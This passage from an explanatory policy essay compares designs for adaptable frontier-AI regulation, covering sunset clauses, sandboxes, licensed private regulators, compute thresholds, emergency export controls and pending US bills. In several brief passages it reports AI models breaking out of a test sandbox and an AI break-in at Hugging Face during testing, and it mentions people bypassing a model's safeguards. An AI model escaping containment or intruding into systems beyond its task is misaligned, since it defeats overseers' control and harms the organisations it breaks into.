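Delegated acts reduce democratic control. Parliament and the member governments can reject one but can't amend it, and Parliament can reject one only if a majority of all its members vote to. Lobbyists also have fewer people to persuade, and the public is less likely to notice.

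California's legislature kept more of the power for itself. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, including the one based on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The department can only recommend changes. To adopt them, the legislature must pass a bill, which normally takes effect the following January.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

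A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a report on how the law is working, but the law stays in force regardless of the findings.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of these permanent. It kept extending a few others until March 2020, when three powers lapsed because the House and Senate could not agree. The expiry dates had changed little for years, and then deadlock ended the powers even though Congress had not decided they were wrong. An AI safety rule with an expiry date could lapse the same way, and companies that disliked it would only need to prevent a vote to renew it.

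Congress has considered using a sunset clause to limit its own interference with the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft under which federal law would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted, so companies that wanted a single national rule would have had a reason to help write a lasting one. But at the recent pace, AI time horizons would double about nine times in three years.

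### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers under an agency's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox in 2016 and accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first year. A company applies and agrees with officials on how many customers it may serve, for how long and with what safeguards. Officials may relax some of their own rules during the trial. The company reports the results, and both sides learn which rules fit the product. The EU's AI Act requires member countries to offer sandboxes for AI.

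(Programmers also call an isolated test environment a sandbox. OpenAI's models broke out of one of those in July 2026. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and doesn't contain anything.)

Sandboxes suit products whose failures are small and visible, such as a program that helps a bank detect fraud. They are a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks, because even one failure could do unacceptable harm. They also risk regulatory capture, since officials who have spent six months helping a company with a product may struggle to reject it.

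### Duties on companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high annual spending on AI research. Rules that apply to individual models need revision when the methods of building models change, but a large developer usually remains large despite such changes. Many of the dangers also depend on how the company behaves, including how it protects its models from theft and what its staff do with unreleased ones.

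American banking law uses a company's size to decide which banks get stricter supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required it for bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets, whatever products they sold. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective. A company's size is easy to measure, but lawmakers can still set the threshold too high, and companies just below it have a reason to lobby to keep it there.

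The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply the idea to AI. Its requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving much of the work to private organisations:

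1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have the skill and independence to achieve those results.
3. Each AI company has to choose one of them and pay for its services.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, inspects the company and enforces compliance.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

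Private regulators can pay market salaries, which government testing centres struggle to do, and can change their methods without a vote. Competition gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of testing. But they also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Suppose a regulator's licence is worth 50 in future fees, and the regulator can earn an extra 5 by passing a client that should have failed. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. The government therefore still needs enough experts of its own to catch a bad regulator, though fewer than it would need to inspect every company.

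Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. A French manufacturer, PIP, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier kept approving its quality controls. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received implants. The EU later made surprise inspections compulsory.

California is moving towards licensed private oversight of AI. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and rules for their independence. He also commissioned a report from a state agency, with Hadfield among its four outside advisers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the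 report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Private regulators would have less freedom than Hadfield and Clark proposed, because the state would write the basic standards itself.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Johnson (2026) observes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers in California and elsewhere are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

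### Rules that take effect by default

An agency with the power to write a rule may never write it. The Environmental Protection Agency had been slow to write the hazardous waste rules that earlier laws required, so in 1984 Congress ordered it to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in stages. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, a complete ban on putting the remaining untreated wastes in landfills would take effect automatically. Lawyers called this a "hammer". It gave waste companies a strong reason to want the standards on time, and the agency issued the final set on the day of the deadline. Kornbluh recommends similar default rules for AI.

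A default works only if somebody with influence wants to avoid it. If the default for AI were that no limit applied, companies would have a reason to slow the agency down. A strict default has drawbacks too, because legislators have to write it years ahead, knowing less than the agency will, and companies suffer if the agency is late. A legislature can also postpone the default, as the EU postponed its high-risk rules when the technical standards weren't ready.

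Lawmakers could apply the idea to compute thresholds. A law might lower a threshold of 10^26 operations by two-thirds every year unless the agency sets another figure. After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

### A training run one hundred times smaller

Suppose a developer discovers how to use 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that used to take 10^26. The new model would fall below the thresholds in both the AI Act and California's law. The table gives estimates of how each design would respond.

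| Design | Who outside the company might notice | Who may act | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad duty | Inspectors, or victims after an accident | A court, without changing the law | The duty applies at once; a disputed case takes years |
| EU decision on one model | The AI Office or the scientific panel | The Commission | Probably months |
| EU delegated act | The AI Office or the scientific panel | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
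| California's annual review | The Department of Technology | The legislature | One to two years |
| Sunset after three years | Legislators, when renewal comes up | The legislature | Up to three years |
| Sandbox | Officials, if the developer applies | The agency, for participants only | Several months |
| Duties on large companies | The agency that supervises them | Nobody needs to for large companies; the legislature for small ones | At once, or years |
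| Licensed private regulators | The developer's own regulator | That regulator for its clients; the state for everyone else | Weeks for clients |
| Threshold that falls by two-thirds a year | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to | A little over four years |

California's figure depends on when the method appears. If it appears just before the January 2027 review, a bill could take effect in January 2028. If it appears just after, the department might not recommend a change until January 2028, and the change would take effect in January 2029. A bill passed by a two-thirds majority can take effect immediately, so the legislature could act faster if it were alarmed enough.

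The developer will know about the method before anyone else and has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. If a design depends on an official response, the delay starts only when someone outside the company finds out. Private regulators who work inside the company have the best chance of noticing early, but they may have promised to keep its secrets. A law would have to require them to tell the government when they find something that makes the rules obsolete.

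Newcomers are much harder to regulate than established developers. At about $2 per chip per hour, the 90-day training run on 32,000 chips described earlier would cost around $140 million. A run one hundred times smaller would cost about $1.4 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Duties on large companies wouldn't apply to most of them. A broad duty would, but there might be no inspector to enforce it.

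Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the newcomers along with many harmless models trained with older methods. The agency would therefore need the power to change what the rule measures as well as the number. The AI Act gives the Commission that power by letting it add tests and other indicators to the threshold. Combining this power with duties on large companies would probably handle a new method better than any single design. Neither would be enough if the developer published the model's weights before anyone noticed.

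### Fast action with few published rules

The export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 took effect faster than most of these designs would allow. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the Commerce Department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws.

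The order denied access only to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Nolan reports that when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, it also split access into restricted tiers because officials thought the model had similar abilities. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to do this, so the restriction may have depended more on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate than on legal power.

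Export law partly explains how quickly the government acted against Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review and from the public notice and comment required of other agencies. Congress wanted officials to be able to stop a sensitive shipment before it left the country. The same exemptions let officials restrict a product used by millions of people without first publishing a standard for it.

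Critics objected mainly to the way officials made these decisions. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The approach also makes favouritism possible. Amazon invests in Anthropic but builds competing models. Without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether officials would have treated a similar report about another company the same way.

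Still, the usual rulemaking process would have been too slow to address a danger in a model that was already on sale. Congress could keep emergency orders fast and make them much less arbitrary by stating in advance what justifies one, limiting how long it can last and requiring officials to publish their reasons.

### What American courts allow Congress to delegate

Congress can give an agency power to make rules if it supplies what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court applied that fairly loose test again in 2025 and upheld a large delegation to the Federal Communications Commission. But two other developments make adaptable rules harder to write.

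For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency decided that the term included small models trained by a new method. A judge who read the term differently could now reject the agency's decision even if it was reasonable.

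But *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. If a statute said that the agency may revise the threshold whenever necessary to cover the most capable models, a judge would mainly check that the agency had stayed within that power and explained its reasons. The ruling is therefore a problem for vague laws and a reason to write the power to update into the statute. So is the Court's 2022 decision in a case about power stations, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance. A nationwide halt to frontier training would almost certainly be such a question.

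The other development is that the president has gained more control over agencies. A 1935 precedent had let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from being fired over policy, but the Supreme Court has since allowed the president to fire the heads of most such agencies at will, as Kornbluh notes. A president who disliked a compute threshold could threaten to replace the officials who set it, and a later president could use the same threat to push the threshold the other way. The power to adjust rules quickly can therefore also be used for political reasons.

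Kornbluh would give a new AI agency its own source of funding and impose mandatory duties and firm deadlines on it, backed by default rules. She would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. These measures limit what a hostile president can do by neglect, but they also make the rules more rigid, because the agency can't update anything that Congress fixes in the statute.

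### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published several proposals for frontier AI, but Congress had passed none of them.

| Proposal | Main designs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A duty to be able to shut systems down; an agency writes the details within 90 days | Introduced 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
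| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan) | Duties that vary with the developer's size; independent audits | Introduced 23 July; revisions outlined in November |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Outside testing, incident reports, liability and emergency powers | Outline published 19 November; bill text still to come |
| Kelly framework | Agencies set hazard levels within six months; federal examiners work inside companies | A framework without bill text |

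The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. That definition should last because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

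The bill's coverage rule is much weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a system is covered only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, and that a company offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The hypothetical new method would cut the cost of training to about $1.4 million, so the law would no longer cover the model. A new system would also have no revenue from the previous year, so it might not be covered during its first months on sale, when people know least about it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write more specific rules about coverage, but it probably couldn't ignore figures set in the statute.

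The bill might not cover even the incident that prompted it, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

A company that defied an emergency shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for the owner of a system that earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But the owner of a system that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might decide to pay. A fine set as a share of revenue would remain effective as companies grew.

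Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would classify models by how dangerous they are. Federal agencies for standards, defence, intelligence and health would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The idea comes from how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. A hazard level would still apply if a new method made training cheaper, because the level depends on what the model can do. Examiners inside the companies would have full access to models during development, so they might also notice such a method early.

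Six months is very little time for so many agencies to agree on hazard levels, especially when ordinary federal rules often take years. The framework also sets no schedule for revising the levels. It places examiners only at companies that develop the most advanced models, so a small developer with a cheap method might never have one.

The SAFE AI Act has the widest range of designs. Kornbluh says it would increase the penalties for wilful violations and make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, which is a broad duty. It would also add "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes", but that will depend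 on who may change its definitions and how. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text.

Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement outright. A ban needs no compute threshold, so training methods that use less compute wouldn't affect it. But because AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, lawmakers would have to define how much human involvement keeps a project legal, and that definition could become outdated as quickly as a threshold.

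Federal law could also slow adaptation by preventing states from acting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has particular influence because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, by its governor's count in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If the Act's own rules then became outdated, states could not add obligations in those areas to make up for it.

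Developers reasonably complain that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. A federal minimum doesn't solve this, but it lets states adopt stricter rules if Congress is slow. Lieu says he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, and the SAFE AI Act would set a minimum. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that offer stronger protection. The sponsors had not published matching bill text by the end of the month.

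AI companies are also trying to influence the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a draft law from Anthropic that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively let only the Commerce Department stop a model. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic did not simply invent a convenient standard. But with a high threshold and a single federal agency, a company would have only one regulator to persuade.

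Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse along with the FRONTIER Act, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be in the party's leadership. Massachusetts has a similar deadline. Its Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as part of an economic development bill. The House version omits this requirement, and the bill will lapse unless the two chambers agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.
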